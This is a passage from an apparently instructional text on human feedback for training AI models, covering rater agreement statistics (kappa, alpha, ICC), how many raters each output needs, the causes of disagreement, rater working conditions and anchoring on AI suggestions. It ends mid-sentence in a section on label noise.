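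In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared teaching through language with teaching by demonstration, using rules of varying difficulty. Both methods worked for a simple rule, such as one based only on colour. Language worked better for rules that combined several features, because a teacher could write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", while people who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Hiding the features from the teacher made language less effective but did not harm demonstrations.

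The learners in both experiments were people, who bring far more shared background to the game than a robot would. Still, raters' comments probably depend on a shared view too. For example, "the bit in the middle dragged" is clear to someone who heard the same recording, but a model that has only the text may be unable to identify the sentence. Raters who comment on speech should therefore have a transcript in which they can mark the passage.

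### Setting up the collection

If a product speaks, the people who judge its answers should listen to them, preferably in the product's own voice. Converting an existing text dataset to speech and keeping the old labels is cheaper, but Broukhim's results suggest that some of those labels would be wrong for listeners, and nobody can yet tell which. In that experiment, listening took 136 seconds per pair and reading took 79, so a budget set for text would cover roughly 40% fewer spoken judgements. Accuracy may be an exception, because facts and structure are easier to check in writing. Listeners could sensibly judge length, clarity and tone while readers check the facts in a transcript.

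Raters who receive two answers one at a time tend to favour the second, so half of them should get answer A first and the other half answer B. This cancels the effect in the average, though each rater's choice still leans towards the second answer. If raters give their marks on a slider, a team can later estimate the effect of order and subtract it from the marks, which it can't do with a simple choice of A or B.

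Teams also need to set the cut-off between a preference and a tie separately for each medium. Counting any gap of 20 points or less as a tie would discard about half of the preferences that Broukhim's listeners declared, but a smaller share of the readers'. A team can run a pilot in which raters both move the slider and name a winner, then choose the gap that best separates winners from ties in that medium. Keeping the numerical marks avoids a cut-off, but the two media still need separate scales. The listeners marked answers about 7 points higher than PRISM's original participants had, while the readers' marks matched the originals almost exactly, so combining the marks unadjusted would make spoken answers look better than they are.

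## Measuring how reliable raters are

In the speech experiment, people who read the same answers under the same conditions often disagreed about which was better. Any team that collects feedback will find such disagreement, and needs to measure it before deciding how many people should judge each output. The common measures are percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation, and the same judgements can look excellent on one and poor on another.

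### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same judgement. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier results for comparisons of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for answers from a "helpful and harmless" assistant, and 60% for music. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, and any two of them agreed on 77–80% of the pairs.

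These figures are hard to compare, partly because the raters had different options. Jin's students could declare a tie, which gave them an extra way to disagree. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. A team could describe the same raters as agreeing 44% of the time or as avoiding contradiction 90% of the time. The second figure is also easy to raise, because two raters who always call a tie never contradict each other.

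### Cohen's kappa

Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater gave each verdict as often as they actually did, but without looking at the outputs.

Suppose two raters agree on 63% of comparisons, and each picks answer A half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26. The raters' agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

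Now suppose two raters check 100 answers for faults, and each marks 90 of them "fine".

| | Second rater: fine | Second rater: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: fine | 82 | 8 |
| First rater: faulty | 8 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 answers, a much higher rate than 63%. But chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11. Kappa is low because, as the table shows, each rater marked ten answers as faulty but they had only two of those in common, and chance alone would produce one.

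Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one verdict is rare, and prefer a statistic called Gwet's AC1. It estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "faulty" verdicts. For the 100 answers, this estimate is 0.18 instead of kappa's 0.82, and AC1 is 0.80. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between kappa and AC1 among people who judged search results. On a question that they answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. Both values correspond to raw agreement of about 88%.

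Whether kappa or AC1 is the better choice depends on what the team needs. Kappa is more suitable when raters are screening for rare but serious faults, because AC1 can be high largely because raters agree that ordinary answers are fine. Publishing the table of counts is clearer still, since readers can use it to calculate either statistic and see how many faults both raters found.

### Krippendorff's alpha

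Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who have judged the same outputs, and in its basic form it treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, allows more raters. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, gaps in the data and different kinds of scale:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For marks on a scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two marks, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. If the squared difference averages 1.5 between two marks for the same answer and 2 between two marks picked at random from all the data, alpha is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

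*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives the same value for a new group of raters who judged comparisons from an existing dataset. Their choices matched those of the original raters 59% of the time. Such low values are common for preferences and don't by themselves show that the raters were careless.

The way software records the data can also lower alpha. Broukhim and colleagues got an alpha of 0.01 for speech and 0.03 for text when they used raters' choices of "A", "B" or "tie". They had varied the order of the answers, so two people who preferred the same answer could record opposite letters. When they used the raters' slider marks instead, alpha was 0.32 for speech and 0.23 for text. Teams should therefore convert each choice from a position to a particular answer before they calculate agreement.

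### The intraclass correlation

For marks on a scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC) has the advantage that it can be broken down into causes. It is the share of all the variation in the marks that comes from consistent differences between the outputs:

ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance. V(raters) is large when some raters are stricter than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, including personal taste and accidental errors. On 30 of Broukhim's prompts, the ratings from people who read the answers had a variance of 59.4 for answers, 170.9 for raters and 470.2 for the rest, which gives an ICC of 0.085. Differences in strictness produced nearly three times as much variation as differences between the answers.

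A rater's strictness matters if a team wants to know whether an answer deserves a 70. It matters much less if each rater marks both answers in a pair, because a strict rater lowers both marks. The ICC for consistency, unlike the ICC for absolute agreement, therefore leaves out V(raters), and gives 0.11 for the same prompts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency ICC larger than the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic error, such as a rater who always marks low.

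An ICC depends on the outputs as well as the raters. If the outputs are all about equally good, even excellent raters will have a low ICC, because there are few differences for them to agree on. On all 100 prompts, the ICC for readers was 0.241, almost three times as high as on those 30. The 30 prompts left out long conversations, and their answers may have differed less in quality. The lowest ICC in the study, 0.032, came from the group that heard the earlier conversation in a single voice, and many raters in that group had barely varied their marks.

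Broukhim and colleagues describe their results using Terry Koo and Mae Li's labels, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives in full: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. These labels are a convention from health research. *Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy* uses another, which calls anything above 0.75 excellent. Neither set was designed to show how much reliability a reward model needs.

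### How many raters each output needs

Averaging several people's marks cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average from the reliability of a single rater, R, and the number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The table applies it to the single-rater figures from Broukhim's experiment.

| Raters per answer | Text | Speech |
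|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Broukhim and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.738 for text and 0.806 for speech with the actual numbers of raters, which averaged 8.9 and 9.2 respectively. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 for a single rater), so the experiment doesn't show that listeners are more reliable than readers.

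Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before. For text, going from one rater to four adds 0.32, and the next five add only 0.18. A paper could truthfully give the reliability of its text ratings as 0.24 for one rater or 0.74 for the average of nine, so readers need to know which kind of figure it reports. If a team trains on individual judgements, the reliability of its labels is 0.24, even if it collected nine for each answer.

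We can also turn the formula round to find how many raters a target requires. For a reliability of 0.75, the number is

k = 3(1 − R) / R

rounded up. That gives 10 raters for the text answers and 7 for speech. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, describes a plan that uses this rule with a pilot. A few raters first judge 30 drawings for creativity and for how recognisable they are, and the results give an estimate of R for each question. The researchers then used the low end of the range of plausible values for R, which called for 12 raters. The best estimate for creativity would have required only about 7, but the caution is sensible because small pilots are unreliable. The 95% interval for Broukhim's text figure runs from 0.170 to 0.299, which means anything from 8 to 15 raters. The 30 prompts with an ICC of 0.085 would have called for 33.

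Other tasks need far fewer people. Schmidt and colleagues collected search-result judgements from at least three people per document, and reliability was 0.57 for one rater and 0.80 for the panel average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average of their ratings had an ICC of 0.996. By the same formula, one of those raters alone would reach about 0.97, so the other eight added little reliability.

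The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### More raters or more outputs

With a fixed budget, using more raters per output means rating fewer outputs. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about this trade-off. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating many documents once produced more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that spending the same budget on fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each, could make significance test results more reproducible.

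The first study aimed to rank systems, and a ranking averages over all the documents, so errors on single documents partly cancel. The second study examined whether a test for a difference between two models would give the same result if repeated, and it treated variation in people's responses as part of what it had to measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) later raised the second kind of estimate further, finding that accounting for each rater's habits across items increased the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

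All three studies are about evaluation. Training data is probably closer to the first case, because a reward model also averages over many prompts as it learns. For training, a reasonable default seems to be many pairs with one or two raters each, with larger panels for test sets and for any output whose individual verdict matters.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

A rater's judgements can also change from one day to the next. Test–retest agreement measures how closely a person's judgements match when they rate the same outputs again later.

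In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that used stored memories about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
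| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, but only ten people took part, and the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent. The overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. People could also answer "about the same", so some of the 32% may have lost a preference without reversing it.

Suppose each person has a settled preference and picks the matching answer with probability a each time, independently. The two choices agree if both match the preference or neither does, so the expected agreement is a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 68% gives a = 0.8, which means one label in five would contradict the rater's own preference. For strong preferences a is about 0.85, so a reward model that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still match only about 85% of their recorded choices. The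 model in the study matched 72.8% of them. The researchers used only strong preferences for this test because slight ones were so inconsistent.

Agreement between two sessions may overstate reliability if people remember their earlier answers, and understate it if they have really changed their minds. Counting only exact matches can also exaggerate small changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw 24 of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same mark for overall similarity to only 16 of those pairs, but no mark moved by more than one point.

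### Spending a rating budget

Suppose a team can pay 30 raters for 100 judgements each. It could use five of each rater's judgements for repeated items and another five for items with known answers.

The 150 repeats are enough to estimate the group's test–retest agreement to within about 7 or 8 percentage points, but five repeats per person are too few to assess individual raters. Repeats should come well after the originals and show the two answers in the opposite order, so that a rater who always picks the first answer will contradict themselves.

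Checks with known answers catch problems that agreement statistics can't. Broukhim and colleagues paired a coherent answer with an obviously nonsensical one and excluded anyone who preferred the nonsense. Raters in the study of similarity sometimes received two identical answers, and gave them the highest similarity mark in 31 of 32 cases. Easy checks like these detect inattentive raters, but someone can pass them and still miss a dangerous dose in a well-written answer. If raters are judging accuracy, some checks should contain a realistic factual error in otherwise good prose.

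This leaves 2,700 judgements, enough for three raters on each of 900 pairs. Some pairs need fewer raters than others, and an AI model can help predict which. Broukhim and colleagues had AI models rate the same answers as people. When the AI scores for two answers were far apart, people tended to agree more. This held for both text and speech with all three AI models they tried, but the correlations were modest, at 0.38 for text and 0.23 for speech with GPT-4o.

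They then drew smaller groups from the eight to ten people who had judged each pair, to see how large a group had to be to pick the same winner as the full panel.

| Gap between the AI scores | One rater picks the panel's winner (text / speech) | Average number of raters for a stable winner (text / speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of pairs | 49% / 52% | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Largest fifth of pairs | 78% / 76% | 2.0 / 2.3 |

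Based on these results, they suggest using two raters for pairs with an AI gap above 23 points for text, or 9 points for speech, and three for all others. They report that this saves about 33% on the large-gap pairs. Only about a fifth of pairs qualify, so it saves about 7% of the whole budget. In our example, the team could judge about 964 pairs instead of 900.

Even this saving is uncertain. The thresholds come from the same 100 prompts that the researchers used to estimate the benefit, and would need recalculating for another AI model. A full panel's average is an imperfect standard, particularly for close pairs, where a different nine people might have picked the other answer. The AI model can also be confidently wrong, so it would be prudent to give a random sample of the pairs with large gaps to a bigger panel and check whether people agree with the model's choice.

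AI scores can also replace some human ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studied how to evaluate descriptions of what parts of a neural network respond to, found that two raters per input usually gave the lowest error for a given budget. When the calculation started from an AI model's estimate, one rater was usually best, but errors in that estimate can carry over into the result.

It is less clear whether the savings should go to close pairs. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a rule for comparing AI systems that assigns more human labels to pairs on which people disagree, while accounting for what each label costs and how much it affects the final ranking. For training, extra labels on a close pair may only confirm that the answers are about equally good, and recording a tie would often be cheaper.

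### How often published work reports agreement

Many papers that rely on human judgements don't report how often raters agreed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by AI models. Only 46% of the papers reported agreement between raters, or 51% of those that stated they had more than one rater. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, and 6% filtered out low-quality data. Papers that gave the number of raters typically used three, and none had calculated in advance how many judgements they needed.

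The count was generous because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however incomplete. It also had some measurement error. In a test using yes-or-no questions about five papers, their coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

Earlier reviews found that fewer papers reported agreement. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found agreement figures in 12 of 44 papers (27%) on summarising long documents. The three reviews covered different kinds of paper, so they only suggest that reporting has become more common. They also covered evaluations, not the collection of training data, where reporting may be more or less common.

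Mei and colleagues caution that an agreement figure alone doesn't show whether an evaluation was good, since low agreement may come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion. Readers still need at least that figure. A useful report names the statistic, gives its confidence interval and the number of raters per output, and states whether the figure applies to one rater or to the average across raters. For an ICC, it should also state whether the figure measures consistency or absolute agreement.

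## Finding out why raters disagree and choosing who rates

An agreement statistic shows how often raters disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. In the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Both reviewers are careful and know the facts, so replacing either wouldn't help. They need to be told whether an answer with a serious omission can pass.

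### Causes, signs and remedies

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater fails easy checks or finishes implausibly fast | Retrain, and replace the rater if it continues |
| Unclear instructions | Many raters ask the same question, or split over one kind of output | Rewrite the instructions and recheck earlier labels |
| Missing expertise | Raters pass easy checks but miss realistic errors in one subject | Replace them for that subject, or give them sources to check against |
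| Different readings of a criterion | Each rater is consistent, but their reasons concern different things | Rewrite the criterion or split it in two |
| Different values | Raters agree on the facts and the criterion, and repeat their verdicts later | Keep the disagreement |
| No settled opinion | One rater's verdict changes when the same item returns | Drop the label or give it less weight |

A team can look for most of these signs by repeating some items, adding others with known answers, and asking raters to explain their judgments in one sentence on a sample of disputed outputs.

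Which outputs divide raters can depend on how the raters are asked to judge them, so discarding those outputs may not remove the cause of the disagreement. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in two ways, rating each answer from 1 to 5 and choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the students' scores differed by three points or more, which happened for 9.8% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped little (0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets).

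With only two raters per item, one rater's mistake can make an item look ambiguous, so some of the low overlap is due to chance. The instructions were also deliberately vague, and raters were asked only about "quality". Even so, it seems wise to have a disputed output judged in another format, or by other raters, before discarding it.

### When raters read a criterion differently

"Helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Showing raters the same item again doesn't reveal these differences, because each rater applies their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or testing statistically whether groups of raters use it differently.

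Another way to find out why raters disagree is to record how each one understood the request. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt and summarise what they think the user wanted before they rate and critique several answers. When two contractors disagree, comparing their summaries would show whether they understood the request differently.

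Tallam's remedies depend on why raters disagree. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the team should correct the label. If the rubric never mentioned deadlines, the team should add them to it and recheck earlier batches. If the user's question lacks essential context, the best answer may be a request for clarification. Raters may also split because two legitimate aims conflict, such as refunding a customer immediately and trying to fix the product first. Tallam argues that the organisation must settle such conflicts through policy, not by a majority vote among contractors.

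### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers to some of them correlated only weakly. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF and sort raters' responses into four kinds. The examples are PRISM scores out of 100.

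| Kind of response | Meaning | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
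| Measurement artefact | The score reflects a problem with the task or the rater's attention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve differences between raters |

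In each example, one person gave all the scores. The two scores for the Kanye West answer make sense if the rater judged it balanced one time and evasive the other.

The tests for telling these kinds apart all ask a person the same thing in two ways. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes. Rewording it without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences, and swapping the order of two answers can catch raters who take shortcuts. Asking several questions about one underlying value shows whether the rater has a coherent position at all. For scores out of 100, a rater's consistency over time might be

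share of repeated items on which |first score − second score| ≤ 15

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could use such measures to give consistent raters more weight in training a reward model.

They then looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). In PluriHarms, which contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) differed by at least that much. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

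In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' backgrounds, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a team couldn't easily have screened for it in advance.

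### How far this evidence goes

Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, partly because the researchers took the type of content into account when classifying each case. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

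Some of the 44 cases may not involve two occasions, because the two answers that a model gave at each later turn in PRISM could have been identical. One case is a long reply in the middle of a discussion about slavery, which is unlikely to have come up word for word in a second conversation. It would be odd for a rater to give different scores to identical answers on one screen, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed over time.

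The 19.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points reported for all 683 pairs. If both were right, the inconsistent fifth of pairs would differ by at least 58 points on average, but the 44 cases, which belong to that fifth, differ by an average of 35.

The PluriHarms result comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores within four of them. For example, they expected a question about winning the trust of children under 12 online to score higher than one about teenagers. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Within these pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

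The filtering result also doesn't show that the changed labels were better. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 will look very consistent, which might explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

They also answer several objections, including that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistency as noise. They reply that an answer given without a real opinion needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that errors biased towards leniency are not ordinary noise. The first reply is stronger, since a model with a leniency parameter for each rater could correct for some of the bias.

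Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. When a greeting is scored both 10 and 100, the label is useless whatever the cause. The cause does matter when assessing the rater, who may be excellent at judging more substantial answers.

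Critics might also say that existing training works well enough because errors average out over many judgements. Errors that raters share don't average out, but Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they don't know how common the problem is or how much it affects finished models. Critics might object that testing raters is too expensive, but the researchers reply that even a small set of repeated items would help. Even if verifiable rewards and AI feedback make human preferences less important, they expect human judgements to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

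### Keeping differences in values

Some disagreement remains after all these tests. Two people may understand an answer and the criterion in the same way, and each stand by their own verdict a month later, but still disagree about whether an assistant should joke about religion, in which case the average of their scores would not represent either person's view.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise earlier research on how raters' backgrounds affect labels. One study found that raters' beliefs and identities influenced which language they called toxic. Another found that language datasets and models agreed more with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people than with those of others. On such questions, the result of a majority vote depends partly on who the team hired. This is compatible with the finding that background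 hardly predicts inconsistency, because a person's background can influence what they prefer without affecting how consistently they prefer it.

Several methods keep these differences. Jury learning, which predates 2025, preserves dissenting views that a single majority label would remove. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues in which the reward model infers each user's outlook as a hidden variable. This method outperformed existing approaches by 10–25%.

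Suppose half of a group prefers answer A by 2 points and the other half prefers answer B by the same amount. An ordinary reward model fits this even split by giving both answers equal scores, so it predicts 50% for everyone. A model that infers which half someone belongs to can predict that person's choice 88% of the time.

Such a model can't separate raters' values from their habits, though. If one group of raters reads "helpful" as "encouraging", the hidden variable may represent that misunderstanding as an outlook. It therefore makes sense to correct the instructions and remove non-attitudes before modeling the remaining differences. The developer must still decide which outlook the model should follow when it has no information about the user.

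### Crowd workers, experts and users

Tallam points out that government officials and citizens can't replace each other as raters, because an official can tell whether an answer quotes a rule correctly, while a citizen can tell whether the instructions are possible to follow.

Recent studies suggest that expertise changes labels most when a fault can't be seen just by reading the output, like the unsafe dose in the bicarbonate example. Some training may not be enough. In the LongRCA study, computer science students needed experts to settle their disagreements about why agents had failed. Experts don't always agree either. For example, physicians sometimes differ on whether an answer meets a specific HealthBench criterion.

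Users know what they wanted, which no outside rater can know for certain. But they can judge only the results they can see. In Kongsilp's 2026 study, for example, simulated customers thanked an agent for booking changes it had failed to make. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for judging how an ordinary reader would react, such as whether they would find an explanation clear. None of these studies had all three groups judge the same outputs, so they don't show how many labels would change if a team switched from one group to another.

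A pilot can answer that question for a particular task. The team gives crowd workers and experts the same few dozen outputs, some with planted errors. If the experts catch many more errors, they are worth paying to judge accuracy and safety, and crowd workers can still judge clarity. If the two groups find the same errors, the money is better spent on rating more outputs.

Raters also need a way to decline a task. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* recounts the Guardian's interviews with people who train AI, some of whom had to assess answers to medical questions that they weren't qualified to judge. A "can't judge" button would let raters request an expert instead of guessing, provided that they didn't lose pay for using it.

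### Working conditions

Raters who seem careless may be responding reasonably to the conditions of their job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 US data workers conducted between April and July 2025. Of these, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

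The researchers recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots. Conditions vary widely, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments. Still, if most raters on a project exceed the time allowed or misunderstand the same rule, retraining them one by one won't help much.

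Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk go further and propose that stress or distress could change what raters prefer. Someone who has spent hours reading disturbing material might, for example, begin to reward answers that offer immediate comfort. The recorded preference would then be

average over rater states s of P(A preferred to B | s)

Suppose raters choose A 70% of the time in their ordinary state but 40% of the time under strain, and half of all judgements come from each state. Overall, they will choose A 55% of the time. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 70%. High agreement between raters wouldn't rule out an effect of strain, because raters who share working conditions may change their judgements in the same way.

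Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with five testable predictions, but they haven't shown that the effect exists. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. A company that keeps time stamps and task histories could check for the effect by giving raters the same pairs of answers at the start of a shift and again after several hours of difficult material.

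Resentment can affect labels more directly. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor said they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Known-answer checks can catch both. A rater who picks at random between two answers has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and one who always picks the worse answer will get none right. But a rater who recognises the checks can answer them properly, so the checks need to look like ordinary work.

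### Anchoring on AI suggestions

To save time, a team may show raters an AI model's judgement and ask them to confirm or correct it. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers that measured how strongly anchoring affects labels.

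The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health. Workers chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, applied to each excerpt. One group worked unaided, and three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, each in a different form: plain text, text labelled as coming from AI, or choices already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

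| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The workers felt more confident and passed basic comprehension checks about as often as before. Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated didn't make people noticeably more sceptical.

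Anchoring also distorted the evaluation of the model, because GPT-4's suggestions changed the human labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's own labels with the human majority, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

The experiment shows that agreement among raters who have all seen the same suggestion is poor evidence of independent judgement. It can't show which labels were right, since the themes are open to interpretation and the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. It also didn't test experts or preference judgements.

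Anchoring matters on factual tasks too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the other participants. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

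Asking raters to correct every fault they report may lead them to report fewer. Teams that want critiques or corrections could have one person mark the faults and another write the corrections.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied on it too much. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task but couldn't assign them at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. The researchers recommend measuring attitudes and choosing a varied group of raters. For preference data, it is safer to hide AI suggestions until the rater has recorded a verdict.

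### Raters who use AI to do the rating

Some raters use AI to do their work. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said colleagues used it "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't show how much of the data is affected.

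If raters secretly use AI, a developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human raters did, so raters who all consult chatbots could have higher agreement statistics and look unusually reliable.

One of the documents tells the people who check contractors' work not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. It says to look instead for an overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation or suspiciously quick work, and not to tell contractors what raised suspicion. None of these signs is conclusive, since some people write repetitively or work fast. Withholding the reasons also makes it hard for contractors to answer an accusation.

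When a rater only clicks on the better answer, there is no writing to examine for signs that a chatbot did the work. Ordinary known-answer checks may not help either, because a good AI model could pass them more easily than a tired person. The checks would have to include cases that people get right and AI judges tend to get wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found possible cases in 2026, when an AI judge preferred polished answers that still contained the error a user had complained about. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a popular chatbot on such items is worth investigating.

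## How errors in feedback reach the trained model

Some recorded judgements will be wrong even after a team has dealt with careless raters and unclear instructions. Researchers call these errors label noise. How much they damage the trained model depends on how many there are and whether they are random or systematic.

### Random and directional errors

Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, but raters press the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The share of labels that favour A is then

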